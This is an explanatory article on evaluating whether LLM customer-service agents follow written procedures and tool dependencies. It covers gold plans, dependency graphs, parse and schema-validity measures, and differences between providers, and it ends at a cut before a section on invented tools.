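# Measuring whether LLM customer-service agents follow procedures and API dependencies

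## What the agent has to obey and how it can fail

A customer-service agent built on a large language model (LLM) talks with customers in ordinary language and operates a company's software to act on their requests, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or booking a flight. Companies have long automated part of this work with telephone menus. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) notes that these menus enforce a rigid decision tree. Callers find them frustrating, but the menus can't skip a step of the procedure. An LLM agent receives the procedure as text and chooses its next action at every turn, so it can adjust to what the customer wants, but it can also skip a step or take two steps in the wrong order. Measuring procedure adherence means comparing the actions an agent takes, and their order, with what the company's rules and software require.

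Companies already use such agents. One is Fin, from the customer-service software company Intercom. In *Fin Procedures explained*, Sher describes how a company's staff write Fin's procedures in plain language, much as they would when training a teammate, and connect Fin to systems such as Shopify and Stripe. Where a step must not vary, staff can add if/else conditions or code.

### What the agent is given

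*FLAP* (Roy, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024), a study at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, gave a range of open language models customer requests such as "Can you book a flight from Boston to San Francisco?" The model received the request, a set of tools and the company's procedure.

A tool, or API (application programming interface), is a function that the agent may call, with named inputs and outputs. The full list of tools is the registry. For trips, Roy and colleagues defined 13 tools, and a flight booking uses six of them, leaving aside three that merely open and close a session:

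| Tool | Inputs | Output | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetAirports | city | airport_code | return airport codes near the city |
| FindFlight | airport_code | flight_id | find flights to or from the airport |
| Confirm | none | confirmation_status | confirm the trip details with the customer |
| CreateTrip | flight_id, confirmation_status | trip_id | create the trip |
| GetPayInfo | none | pay_info | get payment details from the customer |
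| OrderTrip | trip_id, pay_info, confirmation_status | order_status | place the booking |

(The paper's own list of definitions shows no input for GetAirports, but its opening diagram and its worked example both pass the tool a city.)

The model doesn't run these functions itself. In a working system, it writes a tool's name and arguments, and the company's application executes the call and sends back the result. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the developer guide for its current models, describes this arrangement. Developers declare each tool's name, description and input schema, but the definition has no separate field for what the tool returns, whereas Roy and colleagues list both inputs and outputs in the prompt. On OpenAI's interface, a model can tell that GetAirports supplies the code FindFlight needs, and so must run first, only if the name or description makes that clear.

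A flow is the company's procedure for one kind of request, written as a sequence of steps in plain language. The flow for booking a flight has three substantive steps, while the agent has six tools. The steps are to suggest flights to the customer, confirm and create the trip, and order the trip. The flow doesn't mention airport codes or payment details, and the agent has to work out that suggesting flights takes both GetAirports and FindFlight. Balaji and colleagues make the same distinction between tools, which perform single operations, and tasks such as "identity verification", which may take several tools to complete.

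From all this the agent must produce a plan, meaning the sequence of calls it intends to make, written down before anything runs.

### Two sources of order

A prerequisite is a call or step that must happen before another is allowed. Some prerequisites exist because one call needs data that another returns. FindFlight needs an airport code, and only GetAirports returns one, so GetAirports must be called before it. CreateTrip needs the flight that FindFlight returns, and OrderTrip needs a trip from CreateTrip and payment details from GetPayInfo. A reader can work out this order from the table of inputs and outputs without knowing anything about the travel business.

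Other prerequisites come from the business's own rules and appear only in the flow, not in the table. Confirm and GetPayInfo take no input, so nothing in the software prevents an agent from asking the customer to confirm the trip before it has found any flights, or from opening the conversation with a request for card details.

A business rule can also be a data requirement. "Confirm before ordering" is a business rule, but OrderTrip also takes confirmation_status as an input, so the agent needs that value to make the call. Companies can build rules into their tools this way on purpose. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents in retail and air travel, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built some of the shop's and airline's restrictions into the tools, which return an error if, for example, the agent uses a payment method missing from the customer's profile. They left other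 rules to the agent, such as how many bags a passenger has to pay for. If the agent breaks one of these, the call goes through without an error.

An agent can also bypass data prerequisites. A language model may well fill in ORD, the code for a Chicago airport, from memory without calling GetAirports, and the search would work in that case. The guess is riskier for a small town or a city with several airports, and a list of tool names alone is not enough to tell whether the model guessed.

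Rules are also easier to change than software. A company that decides to recommend add-ons before checkout changes its flow, perhaps without changing any of its tools. Roy and colleagues give this as a reason for supplying flows in the prompt instead of training a model on them.

### The FLAP task

Roy and colleagues wrote a dataset to test whether models respect both kinds of order. It covers four areas of business, which they call domains, and 13 kinds of request, called intents. Each intent has exactly one flow.

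| Domain | Intents | APIs | Dependencies between APIs | Customer queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip booking | book a car, a hotel or a flight | 13 | 13 | 60 |
| Insurance | buy a policy, cancel one, add a member | 15 | 13 | 60 |
| Banking | open an account, report a problem, cancel a transaction | 14 | 15 | 60 |
| Restaurants and rides | book or cancel a table, book or cancel a ride | 22 | 19 | 80 |
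| Total | 13 | 64 | 60 | 260 |

The queries are synthetic. Falcon-40B-instruct, an open model, paraphrased a sample request for each intent. The researchers reviewed the paraphrases, judged 94% correct, discarded those that did not fit the intent, and ended with 20 per intent.

Each prompt tells the model to act as a customer care agent, lists the domain's tools and one or more of its flows, quotes the customer's request and asks for a step-by-step plan. In the harder setting, the prompt includes all three or four of the domain's flows, so the model must first find the right one. In the easier setting, it includes only the relevant flow. Roy and colleagues also varied whether the model writes a short sentence of reasoning, a "thought", before each call.

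No tool calls are executed, so the model sees no search results. It also gets no reply from the customer, who is assumed not to change their mind, and it chooses tools without having to fill in their arguments correctly. Every query can be resolved with the available tools and has only one correct plan. These simplifications make scoring easy, because a program can compare a list of tool names with a single reference list. They also make the task less realistic, since in a real conversation a flight may sell out or the customer may correct the destination partway through. The study mainly aimed to test a decoding method, also named FLAP, that steers a model towards permitted calls as it writes, but the measures apply to plans produced by any method.

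Roy and colleagues rejected two earlier collections of customer-service dialogue. One was STAR, for which Mosig, Mehri and Kober (2020) gathered 5,820 dialogues across 24 tasks and 13 domains, with one crowd worker playing the customer and another, the "wizard", playing the system. Roy and colleagues describe STAR as having APIs but no flows, which is too strong, because the wizards worked from a flow chart for each task. They did not always follow it. On average, they began with their questions in the expected order in 91% of the single-task dialogues. The second objection, that STAR has few dependencies, holds up better. It has only 10 among 25 APIs, or 0.4 per API, while the FLAP dataset has 60 among 64. With so few dependencies to violate, models would look better at following them on STAR than they really are.

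The other candidate was ABCD, the *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (2021) by Derek Chen and colleagues. It has more than 10,000 human-to-human dialogues covering 55 intents, each requiring its own sequence of actions under company policy. It has the opposite gap, because according to Roy and colleagues it contains flows for a few tasks but not the APIs needed to carry out their steps, so there are no data dependencies to test.

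### A gold plan and three flawed ones

The gold plan is the reference sequence judged correct. In the flight example, it follows from the flow and the six tools. Three other plans show what can go wrong.

| Plan | Calls, in order | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | GetAirports, FindFlight, Confirm, CreateTrip, GetPayInfo, OrderTrip | reference for the flight flow |
| A | FindFlight, Confirm, OrderTrip | Mistral-7B, ordinary prompting |
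| B | GetAirports, FindFlight, GetPayInfo, Confirm, CreateTrip, OrderTrip | MPT-7B, reduced version of FLAP's decoding |
| C | GetAirports, FindFlight, FindFlight, BookTrip, Confirm, OrderTrip | constructed example |

The dataset's gold plan also begins with the dummy calls InitSystem and Start and ends with Finish. These calls show the model the format and mark where a plan stops. They are omitted here because they have nothing to do with flight booking.

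Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote Plan A in response to the Boston request. The plan reads like a literal rendering of the flow, with one call each for the suggest, confirm, and order steps. It leaves out everything the flow leaves implicit, so FindFlight gets no airport code, and OrderTrip gets neither a trip nor payment details.

MPT-7B, another small open model, generated Plan B for a flight from New York to Chicago. The plan has all six calls, and each would have its inputs in time. But it requests payment details before the customer has confirmed anything, and that request belongs to the last step of the flow. The model's thought just before that call was "I have suggested flights to the customer", which has nothing to do with payment. The version of FLAP used for this plan lacked the component that matches each thought to the call after it.

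No model wrote Plan C. It searches for flights twice and then calls BookTrip, a plausible name for a tool that does not exist.

Five kinds of failure need counting. The most basic is unreadable output, from which a program cannot extract any calls. All the plans above are readable, but ToolLLaMA, a model trained specifically to use tools, failed to produce a readable plan so often that Roy and colleagues left it out of their results. An invented tool, or API hallucination, is a call to something outside the registry, such as BookTrip in Plan C. That plan is artificial, but real models make the same error. When asked for a rental car, ToolAlpaca called SuggestCars instead of the real tool, FindRentalCar. Missing and surplus calls are differences from the gold plan. A missing call appears only in the gold plan, like GetAirports in Plan A, and a surplus call appears only in the model's plan,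 like the second FindFlight in Plan C. A prerequisite violation is a call made when one of its prerequisites has not been done. The prerequisite may come later in the plan, as with the early GetPayInfo in Plan B, or never, as with FindFlight in Plan A. Repetition is a call that duplicates an earlier one, and in extreme cases it becomes a loop. For a trip from San Diego to Dallas, MPT-7B suggested flights, hotels, rental cars and car insurance, then kept repeating those four suggestions.

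The categories overlap, so a single mistake can lower more than one score. The second FindFlight in Plan C is both a surplus call and a repetition, and BookTrip is both an invented tool and a surplus call.

### Why a correct result is not enough

An outcome check tests only the final result, such as whether the company's database now contains the right booking. This is simpler than checking whether the agent followed the plan, but a procedure can require things that don't show up in the result.

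*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from banking. A customer calls to dispute a transaction they never authorized. If the bank requires written confirmation of such reports, US Regulation E obliges it to tell the customer so during the call and give the address to write to. Suppose two agents handle this call and both file the dispute correctly, but only one gives the customer this notice. The two dispute records are identical, so an outcome check accepts both, even though one customer doesn't know they need to send a letter. Yu and colleagues call the run without the notice a false pass.

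The same can happen with the flight. If an agent places the order without asking for confirmation, and the customer wanted that exact ticket, the booking in the database is still correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full marks in τ-bench after issuing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed, because the benchmark compares the final database with the expected one and checks the agent's replies for required information. To distinguish such a run from a proper one, an evaluator needs a call-by-call record of what the agent did and a written standard to compare it with.

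## Writing the gold plan and the dependency graph

The written standard for an agent's calls consists of a gold plan, which lists the calls in order, and a dependency graph, which explains that order with an arrow from each prerequisite to the call or step that needs it. The evaluator needs one graph for the tools and another for the steps of the flow. An evaluator who draws both graphs before writing the plan can use them to catch mistakes in it.

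The work has five steps:

1. List the tools with their inputs and outputs.
2. Draw an arrow wherever one tool's output is another tool's input.
3. Draw the steps of the flow, with an arrow from each step to the one that has to wait for it.
4. Write the gold plan by deciding which tools carry out each step.
5. Check the plan against both graphs, one call at a time.

### From a list of tools to a graph

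The list should cover the whole registry, including tools that the request doesn't need. Irrelevant tools make an agent's task harder, as Nandi, Datta and colleagues found in *SOP-Bench* (2025), a test of agents on written industrial procedures. On a video-annotation procedure that takes six tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 37% of the tasks right when it had only those six, but 20.8% when it had 20 unnecessary tools as well.

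Each tool also needs a single name throughout. In Roy and colleagues' published tables, the flight plan calls GetPaymentInformation, but the tool list has GetPayInfo, because they shortened some names to fit the page. A reader will see that these are the same tool, but a program that compares names will report a call to an invented tool.

The six flight-booking tools take seven inputs in total. The customer supplies the city, and each of the other six inputs comes from exactly one of the tools, so the graph has six arrows, shown here with the data they carry:

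- GetAirports → FindFlight (airport code)
- FindFlight → CreateTrip (flight)
- Confirm → CreateTrip (confirmation)
- Confirm → OrderTrip (confirmation)
- CreateTrip → OrderTrip (trip)
- GetPayInfo → OrderTrip (payment details)

Roy and colleagues draw their graphs by this rule, and applying it to their full tool lists gives the 60 arrows they report. The rule works well there because they gave the same piece of data the same name nearly everywhere. In a company's real software, one tool might return a "booking_ref" that another takes as "trip_id", and a program that matches names would miss the arrow.

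*GOAT* (2025), a framework for training agents to use tools, avoids this problem by running the tools. A strong language model makes up arguments for one tool, runs it, and checks whether the result can fill an input of another. Testing every pair this way would be impractical, since a registry of 148 tools has 21,756 ordered pairs. *GOAT* therefore starts with far too many arrows, removes the clearly impossible ones with quick filters, and runs the tools only for the rest. People can draw the arrows instead, but this is slow. In *In-N-Out* (2025), a dataset of graphs that link individual inputs and outputs, annotators' time and attention became a significant bottleneck as the number of pairs grew. Automatically built graphs still performed worse than the reference graphs.

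An arrow drawn from inputs and outputs shows a possible source for a value, but not necessarily a required one. A customer who asks for a flight "from BOS to SFO" has already given the airport codes, so an agent that skips GetAirports may have done nothing wrong. The evaluator has to decide whether company policy requires the lookup, and write that down.

### Fifteen orders or one

Six calls can come in 720 orders, and the six arrows rule out most of them. OrderTrip has to be last, because each of the other five calls feeds it, directly or through another call. CreateTrip has to follow GetAirports, FindFlight and Confirm. Those three calls have three possible arrangements, because GetAirports has to come before FindFlight, while Confirm can go first, second or third. GetPayInfo can go in any of five places before, between or after these four calls. That makes 3 × 5 = 15 valid orders.

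Some of the 15 ask for payment or confirmation before looking for flights, which the flow doesn't allow. To combine the flow's chain of three steps with the tool graph, the evaluator assigns each tool to a step:

| Flow step | Call | Needs data from | Must also wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest flights | GetAirports | the customer | nothing |
| Suggest flights | FindFlight | GetAirports | nothing |
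| Confirm and create the trip | Confirm | nothing | FindFlight |
| Confirm and create the trip | CreateTrip | FindFlight, Confirm | nothing |
| Order the trip | GetPayInfo | nothing | CreateTrip |
| Order the trip | OrderTrip | CreateTrip, GetPayInfo, Confirm | nothing |

The last column contains the two arrows that come only from the flow. If Confirm must come after FindFlight, five of the 15 orders remain. If GetPayInfo must also come after CreateTrip, only the gold plan remains.

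The evaluator can check a plan against this table mechanically by going through the calls in order, keeping a list of those already made, and confirming that each call's prerequisites are on the list. Plan B has all its data in time, so it is one of the 15 orders, but it fails at its third call, GetPayInfo, because CreateTrip hasn't happened yet.

The flow doesn't include payment, so that verdict depends on where the evaluator places GetPayInfo. Roy and colleagues put it in the ordering step, a sensible reading because customers may not want to give card details before they have agreed to a trip. But only someone who knows the business can say whether it matters when the agent collects those details. If it doesn't, the evaluator should leave out the arrow from CreateTrip to GetPayInfo, and Plan B becomes correct.

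The flow graph matters even more where a safety check returns nothing that a later tool uses. In the ride-booking domain, Authenticate verifies the customer and the booking, but CancelRide takes only the ride's ID and a refund method. If only data dependencies set the order, an agent could cancel the ride first and authenticate the customer afterwards. Later tools don't use the output of ValidateInsurance or ValidateTransaction either, so only the flow graph determines when those checks must run.

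A company can close some of these gaps by changing the tools. In the insurance domain, Confirm takes an insurance ID, so the agent has to get the ID before it asks the customer to confirm. If the travel version of Confirm took a flight ID, the software would enforce one of the two flow arrows.

### When the arrows are not enough

In a simple graph, every arrow into a call marks a compulsory step. This doesn't work for CreateTrip, which takes a flight, a hotel or a car. Roy and colleagues' graph for the whole travel domain has arrows from all three search tools to CreateTrip, and their rule permits a call only when all its parents are done. Taken literally, that rule would require an agent to search for hotels and rental cars before booking a flight. The prerequisite should be "Confirm, and at least one of FindFlight, FindHotel and FindRentalCar". For a flight request, even this is too loose,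 because a hotel search would satisfy it. Drawing a separate graph for each intent, with only the tools that intent needs, is stricter and easier to read.

Branches are harder, because the right calls depend on what an earlier call returns. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a manual for ordering office hardware. If the item is in stock, the agent assigns a warehouse picker to fetch it. If it is out of stock and will arrive in less than seven days, the agent places a priority order. If it will take more than seven days, the agent has to look for a refurbished unit in an older system, and may place a standard order only if none turns up within 24 hours. No single sequence of calls is therefore correct for "order me a monitor". (The manual has no rule for an item that will take exactly seven days, so an evaluator would have to ask about that case.) One solution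 is to fix the facts of each test case, such as whether the monitor is in stock, so that only one branch applies.

A dependency graph can't express forbidden calls either, such as placing a purchase order when the monitor is in stock. A gold plan covers them indirectly, because any call outside the plan is surplus, but a harmless extra lookup then counts the same as an unwanted purchase. A gold plan that leaves out optional calls also makes permitted actions look like errors.

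Anand and colleagues handle all of these with a small set of written rules, which they call checks. A program applies these checks to a trace, the recorded sequence of calls and results from a run. The examples below apply the checks to flight booking.

| Rule | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| call | this call must occur | OrderTrip occurs |
| no_call | this call must not occur | FindHotel never occurs |
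| or | at least one of these must hold | FindFlight or FindRentalCar occurs |
| before, after | if this call occurs, it must come before or after another | GetPayInfo, if it occurs, comes after Confirm |
| precedes, follows | both calls must occur, in this order | Confirm precedes OrderTrip |

The last two rows differ in whether both calls must occur. The rule "GetPayInfo after Confirm" suits an optional call because a trace with no payment request satisfies it. "Confirm precedes OrderTrip" fails unless both calls occur.

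Some flows without branches still allow more than one order. Roy and colleagues state that their dataset has no cases with several valid plans, but their own graphs allow several for three of the 13 intents. To book a restaurant, the agent asks for the time, city and budget, in any of six orders, before searching. It then needs the customer's name and choice of restaurant, in either order, before booking, which makes 12 valid plans. Booking a ride also has 12, and opening a bank account has two. This doesn't affect the published scores, because Roy and colleagues count missing and surplus calls regardless of order and check order against the graphs. But an evaluator who required an exact match to a single gold plan would mark 11 of the 12 restaurant plans wrong.

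Listing every valid sequence is practical when there are two but tedious when there are 12, and five independent questions would allow 120. Storing each API call's prerequisites and accepting any order that respects them is simpler. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) uses this format for its reference plans. The plans answer managers' questions about a contact centre's calls, such as how quality scores compare across unresolved calls, but the format would work for customer requests too. Each step has a "depends_on" list of the earlier steps it must wait for. In one plan, two steps fetch different scores for the same calls, so both depend on step 3 and can run at the same time, and the final comparison waits for both. A program rejects any plan whose dependencies form a loop, and expert annotators review the final versions.

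A single sequence is therefore a fair reference for the flight flow, provided the company requires both arrows that the flow adds. If only the order of independent calls can vary, a set of sequences works for two or three valid orders, and a list of prerequisites is better for more. Rules are necessary when the right calls depend on a tool's result or a customer's answer, or when some calls are optional or forbidden. They are harder to write and read than a sequence, so they make little sense for a flow that doesn't need them.

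### Auditing the reference

Errors in a reference cause errors in every score based on it. For example, the gold plan for buying insurance in the published FLAP tables, without the opening and closing calls, is GetItem, GetQuote, GetDemographicDetails, OrderInsurance. But the list of tools gives payment information as the only input of OrderInsurance, and the plan never calls GetPaymentInformation, the only tool that returns it.

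If the scoring used the tables as printed, no plan could get full marks for this intent. A plan that included a call to get the missing payment details would have a surplus call, while a plan identical to the gold plan would violate a prerequisite at OrderInsurance. The intent accounts for 20 of the 260 queries, or about 8%, so the effect on the averages is probably small. It would matter more to a company whose most common request is to buy insurance.

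The other 12 gold plans have no unmet inputs, but the tool lists contain another apparent slip. In three domains, the closing call Finish takes the result of the main action, such as an order status, as its input. In the restaurant and ride domain, the table lists the four corresponding results as outputs of Finish and gives it no input. The 19 arrows reported for that domain match the table as printed. Listing the results as inputs instead would give 23. Without those inputs, the API graph would allow an agent to close the session before booking anything, and only the flow graph would catch the error.

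A short program could find the missing payment call by going through each gold plan, collecting the outputs produced so far, and stopping at any call whose inputs aren't among them. It should also confirm that every name in the plan is in the registry. But it can't detect a rule that nobody wrote down. If the flow for cancelling a policy left out the validation step, every call would still have its inputs, and the plan would pass every check.

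Some flaws are in the procedure itself. Nandi and colleagues reproduce part of a real patient-registration procedure from a health science centre in Texas. Two of its steps require staff to verify the patient's insurance, with no explanation of how to do it or why it has to happen twice. An experienced clerk may know the reason, but someone drawing a graph has to ask, because the second verification could be a separate requirement or a leftover from an earlier version.

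### Generating checks from a manual

Writing and auditing references by hand is manageable for 13 short flows but harder for a manual with hundreds of rules. Anand and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems built MANTRA to automate most of the work. A language model writes two descriptions of the same rules, and a solver looks for disagreements between them.

The process starts by cutting the manual into passages and asking a model which passages refer to each other. A program then selects passages, usually two to four. The model picks the tools these passages involve and writes four test scenarios. Each scenario has a request for the agent and a fixed set of facts, such as whether an item is in stock.

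For each scenario, the model writes checks of the kinds shown above. Separately, it describes the same passages as a set of conditions, which Anand and colleagues call a world model. Every tool has preconditions, which must hold before the agent may call it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. For example, the agent may assign a warehouse picker only if it has checked the inventory, and afterwards the order has a picker.

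A program translates both descriptions into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver, which either finds values that satisfy a set of conditions or shows that none exist. Z3 looks for a trace of at most 16 calls on which the two descriptions disagree. It first searches for traces that pass every check but break a precondition in the world model. Finding one suggests that the checks are too loose or the world model is too strict. Then, for each check, it searches for a trace that the world model allows and that fails only that check. Finding one may mean that the check is too strict.

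In one scenario, an employee needs a monitor that is in stock. The first version of the checks required the agent to check the inventory and assign a picker, but didn't specify which came first. The solver found a trace in which the agent assigned the picker before checking the inventory. The trace passed the checks but violated the world model, so the system added a rule that the inventory check must come before the assignment.

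Even the repaired rule's formula, as written in the paper, requires only that some inventory check come before some assignment. An agent that assigned a picker, checked the inventory and then assigned a picker again would satisfy it. The "after" rule requires an earlier inventory check for every assignment, so combining it with "call" would be safer.

When the solver finds a disagreement, a language model judges which description is wrong and proposes a repair. It tries repairing the world model first, because all four scenarios share it, and then the individual checks. A program applies the repair and the solver searches again, for up to five rounds. Cases with remaining disagreements go to a human reviewer, although Anand and colleagues discarded theirs.

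The paper starts with 703 test cases generated by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and keeps 285, about 41%. These cover six domains: office procurement, airline cabin safety, a doctor's guide from a video game, and the retail, airline and telecom policies of the τ-bench family. The airline counts are inconsistent, with 57 cases in the final set but only 49 listed as passing the first search. The paper advertises manuals of more than 50 pages, but only the cabin-safety manual is that long, with 16,644 words and 148 tools. The others have between 566 and 3,715 words. The evidence on long manuals therefore comes from 43 tasks, which average 2.8 checks each, compared with 5.6 in office procurement.

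### What agreement cannot guarantee

Anand and colleagues don't claim to certify that their checks match the manual. The solver only shows that two descriptions agree on traces of up to 16 calls, and the same model wrote both from the same passages. If the model misreads a rule the same way twice, the solver can't detect the error. Anand and colleagues read all the cases that passed and report that they never found the same hallucination in both descriptions, though they did remove some cases and edit others.

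A shared omission is harder to spot than a shared hallucination, and one of their printed cases seems to contain one. An employee asks for a laptop that is in stock. The checks require the agent to assign a warehouse picker and forbid a purchase order, but don't require it to look up the stock. The world model allows the assignment whenever the laptop is in stock, even if the agent never looked it up, so an agent that guessed would pass.

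Another printed case looks plainly wrong. A patient has a faint glow, a sign of radiation poisoning, for which the manual prescribes anti-radiation medication, but the check requires the agent to give bed rest. If the dataset contains the same check, an agent that followed the manual would fail.

Working from a few passages at a time causes errors too. In one scenario, a patient with diabetes needed food high in glucose, but the check accepted only cookies, the example in the passage, although the manual listed other suitable foods elsewhere, including yogurt and cake. Other checks required an exact match for the delivery address, so "UK" passed and "United Kingdom" failed. Anand and colleagues corrected these by hand, since such checks don't contradict anything in the logic. They also found a rule that their checks couldn't express, which was that cabin crew must not tell passengers about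 a bomb threat. A check could forbid either every announcement, which would be too broad, or one exact sentence, which would be useless.

For SOP-Bench, Nandi and colleagues had experts write the procedures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped refine them and generated the data, tool descriptions and code. Experts then validated each of these, including every data point. The current version, from February 2026, has 2,411 tasks in 12 business domains, such as patient intake, dangerous goods and customer service. Many of the procedures deliberately include ambiguous instructions, irrelevant details and tools that do nearly the same thing. Relying on experts this way gives more assurance than MANTRA can that the material reflects real work, but it takes far more expert time.

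SOP-Bench has a different weakness as a test of procedure. Its reported scores cover only whether the agent finished and whether its final output was correct, although Anand and colleagues list it among benchmarks that evaluate traces. The best combination of model and agent design got every patient-intake task right but only 58% of the "know your business" tasks, which involve verifying a company. Readers can't tell from those scores whether an agent failed because it skipped a step or misread a document, and Nandi and colleagues themselves call for measures of planning and tool choice. The dataset already contains some of the data needed for such measures, since it records the inputs and outputs of every tool call.

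For a company with a dozen short flows, writing the references by hand and running a program over them is probably the better use of time. Generated checks make more sense for a long manual, where people are likely to overlook rules and cross-references. Someone who knows the business should still read the result, as experts did with the procedure graphs in Balaji and colleagues' benchmark, JourneyBench.

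## Checking that each call can be read and that the tool exists

Before a program can compare an agent's calls with a gold plan, it has to find those calls in the model's output and check that each one names a real tool. These are the simplest measurements in the set, but the results depend on decisions that are easy to overlook, such as whether to repair a broken call and whether to count an unreadable plan as a failure or leave it out of the average.

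### Getting from text to calls

In the FLAP task, the model writes its plan as ordinary text. Each step has a thought, then a tag, then the tool's name with a pair of brackets. A short program can search for the tags and collect the tool names in order. Parsability is the share of outputs for which this works.

Interfaces such as OpenAI's offer native function calling instead. The developer receives each call as structured data, with the tool's name in one field and its arguments in another. The model still writes the call as text, in a format it learned in training, often JSON (a common text format for structured data). A parser in the provider's software then sorts this text into fields, so the evaluator doesn't have to extract the call.

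That parser can fail too. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026), a set of test results for its model-serving software, has a category for cases where raw call syntax ends up in the reply instead of the structured fields. NVIDIA counts these separately from failures it attributes to the model. A customer might then see a line of code, and the booking would not happen.

Models also write calls that no parser could be expected to read. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tested models with fewer than two billion parameters, small enough to run without a graphics processor. Some wrote Python examples instead of JSON, wrapped the call in explanations or stopped halfway through. Of 658 failures, 588 happened because the program could not recover any JSON, and 27 because the tool's name was wrong. The 27 is a minimum because the program recorded only the first error in each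 output, and a call with broken JSON may also have named the wrong tool.

Reading a call and validating it are separate tests, because a readable call can still be invalid. The validator in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) checks that the tool exists, that the argument names match its definition with no required ones missing, and that each value has the right data type. In *MemToC* (2026), Llama models made 458 type errors, most of them from putting quotation marks around true or false, which makes the value a string instead of a Boolean. Counting these calls as unreadable would wrongly suggest that the models can't write calls at all.

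An output with no call needs its own category. FLAP prompts the model for a plan, so an output without calls is a failure there. In a live conversation, the agent may be right to ask which city the customer is leaving from before it calls anything, or it may be skipping a tool it should have used. *MemToC* reports this "silent abstention" separately from malformed calls, because a model that skips the tool can still give the right answer if it has memorized the value the tool would have returned.

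Some output is unreadable because the evaluator set the length limit too low. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested one model, Qwen3-8B, on a set of mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of its answers. With a limit of eight tokens (words or pieces of words), the model got 0.08% right, and with 1,024 tokens it got 93.18%. Plans that include a thought before each call are longer than bare lists of calls, so a tight limit could cut off the last calls and make it look as if the model left out the call to order the trip. Evaluators can detect this by recording how many outputs hit the limit.

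### Whether to repair broken output

The extraction program can affect a score as much as the model does. Verma scored one saved set of Qwen3-8B's mathematics answers with three different rules for finding the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. A program that looks for tool calls relies on similar assumptions about markers and punctuation.

A sensible rule is to repair whatever the production system would repair. If the company's software strips explanatory text around a call before running it, the evaluator should too, because customers will never encounter that failure. Someone comparing how well models plan might repair more, but should then publish parsability before and after repair.

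Repairs should also be limited to formatting, such as adding a missing bracket, which doesn't change which tool is called. Changing BookTrip to CreateTrip requires guessing the intended tool, and it removes an error that the next measurement is supposed to count.

Another option is to reject the call and let the agent try again. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, return an error to the model when a call doesn't fit the tool's definition, and judge the attempt by the actions the model eventually carries out. This is closer to how a deployed agent works, but it measures recovery from errors as well as first attempts, so the results aren't comparable with those from a test like FLAP, where the model writes its plan once.

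### Unreadable plans belong in the average

Suppose two models each receive 100 flight requests. Model X produces 100 readable plans, 80 of which are correct. Model Y produces 60 readable plans, 54 of which are correct.

| Model | Readable plans | Correct plans | Correct, as a share of readable plans | Correct, as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Y | 60 | 54 | 90% | 54% |

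If the evaluator drops the unreadable plans, Y looks ten points better. For customers, it is 26 points worse, because 40 of them got nothing. Dropping these plans distorts the comparison more if Y's output tends to break on difficult requests, because the remaining plans are then the easy ones.

For a pass-or-fail score, the remedy is to count every unreadable plan as a fail. For a score such as the number of edits, one reasonable convention is to treat an unreadable plan as an empty one, which for a flight lacks all six calls. The share of invented tools has no natural value for a plan with no calls, so the best an evaluator can do is report parsability next to it.

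Roy and colleagues disclosed that they left out ToolLLaMA because its output was unreadable. But their main comparison covers ten models, all with at least partly readable output, so a reader who looks only at the numbers won't learn that an eleventh failed outright. A row giving ToolLLaMA's parsability, with dashes in the other columns, would have made this clear.

### One model, different providers

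The strongest recent evidence about malformed calls comes from tests of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Any provider can download the model and sell access to it, so the same weights run on many systems. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each provider 4,000 requests and counts how many of the tool calls it gets back fit the tool's schema, the formal description of its inputs. The results below are from 15 November 2025. vLLM and SGLang are open-source programs for running models.

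| Provider or software | Valid calls, Kimi K2-0905 | Valid calls, Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.91% |
| Chutes | 96.70% | 83.05% |
| vLLM | 76.00% | 87.22% |
| SGLang | 73.13% | 95.52% |
| Together | 71.96% | 84.63% |

A company using K2-0905 could therefore see anything from no invalid calls to more than one in four, depending on where it bought access. DeepInfra's figures show that a provider's good result with one model did not guarantee a good result with the next. Moonshot AI has an interest in the comparison because it sells access itself, though it has published the test program and half of the requests. Its later *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released alongside the Kimi K2.6 model, describes the differences between providers as widespread but gives no figures for individual providers.

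*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's post on the vLLM project's blog, explains where some of the errors came from. On the first attempt, K2-0905 produced 218 valid calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. The problems were in how vLLM built prompts and parsed calls, not in the model's weights. The largest was that vLLM left off the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. vLLM also converted empty messages into a form that the prompt template couldn't handle, which put stray code into the conversation. The parser expected every call to have an ID such as "functions.search:2", so when the model wrote "search:2", the parser crashed and threw away a valid call.

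After fixes to the template, the number of valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007 (the post's text gives 971 in one place). But the system also attempted more calls, 1,325 instead of 248, and the share that were valid fell from 88% to 76%. Judged by that percentage alone, the repairs made things worse, because it leaves out requests where the model should have called a tool and didn't. Dropping unreadable plans causes the same problem.

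Moonshot AI guards against this with a second score, which measures whether a provider's copy of the model calls a tool on the same requests as the official service. For K2-0905, it considers anything above 80% acceptable, since repeated runs of the official service agree about 84% of the time. Groq, another provider, had 100% valid calls but scored 69.52% on this measure because it often differed from the official service on when to call a tool.

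Some of the calls that still failed on vLLM after the fixes were readable but named tools that the current request didn't offer. The model was trying to reuse an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's own service prevents this with its Enforcer component, which limits the model to the tools on offer. Schema enforcement also fixed the Llama models' errors in *MemToC*, but it depends on the serving software too. With enforcement on, all 302 rejected calls from Mistral, another open model, were unreadable as JSON, which *MemToC* attributes partly to a server defect.

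### Four kinds of invention

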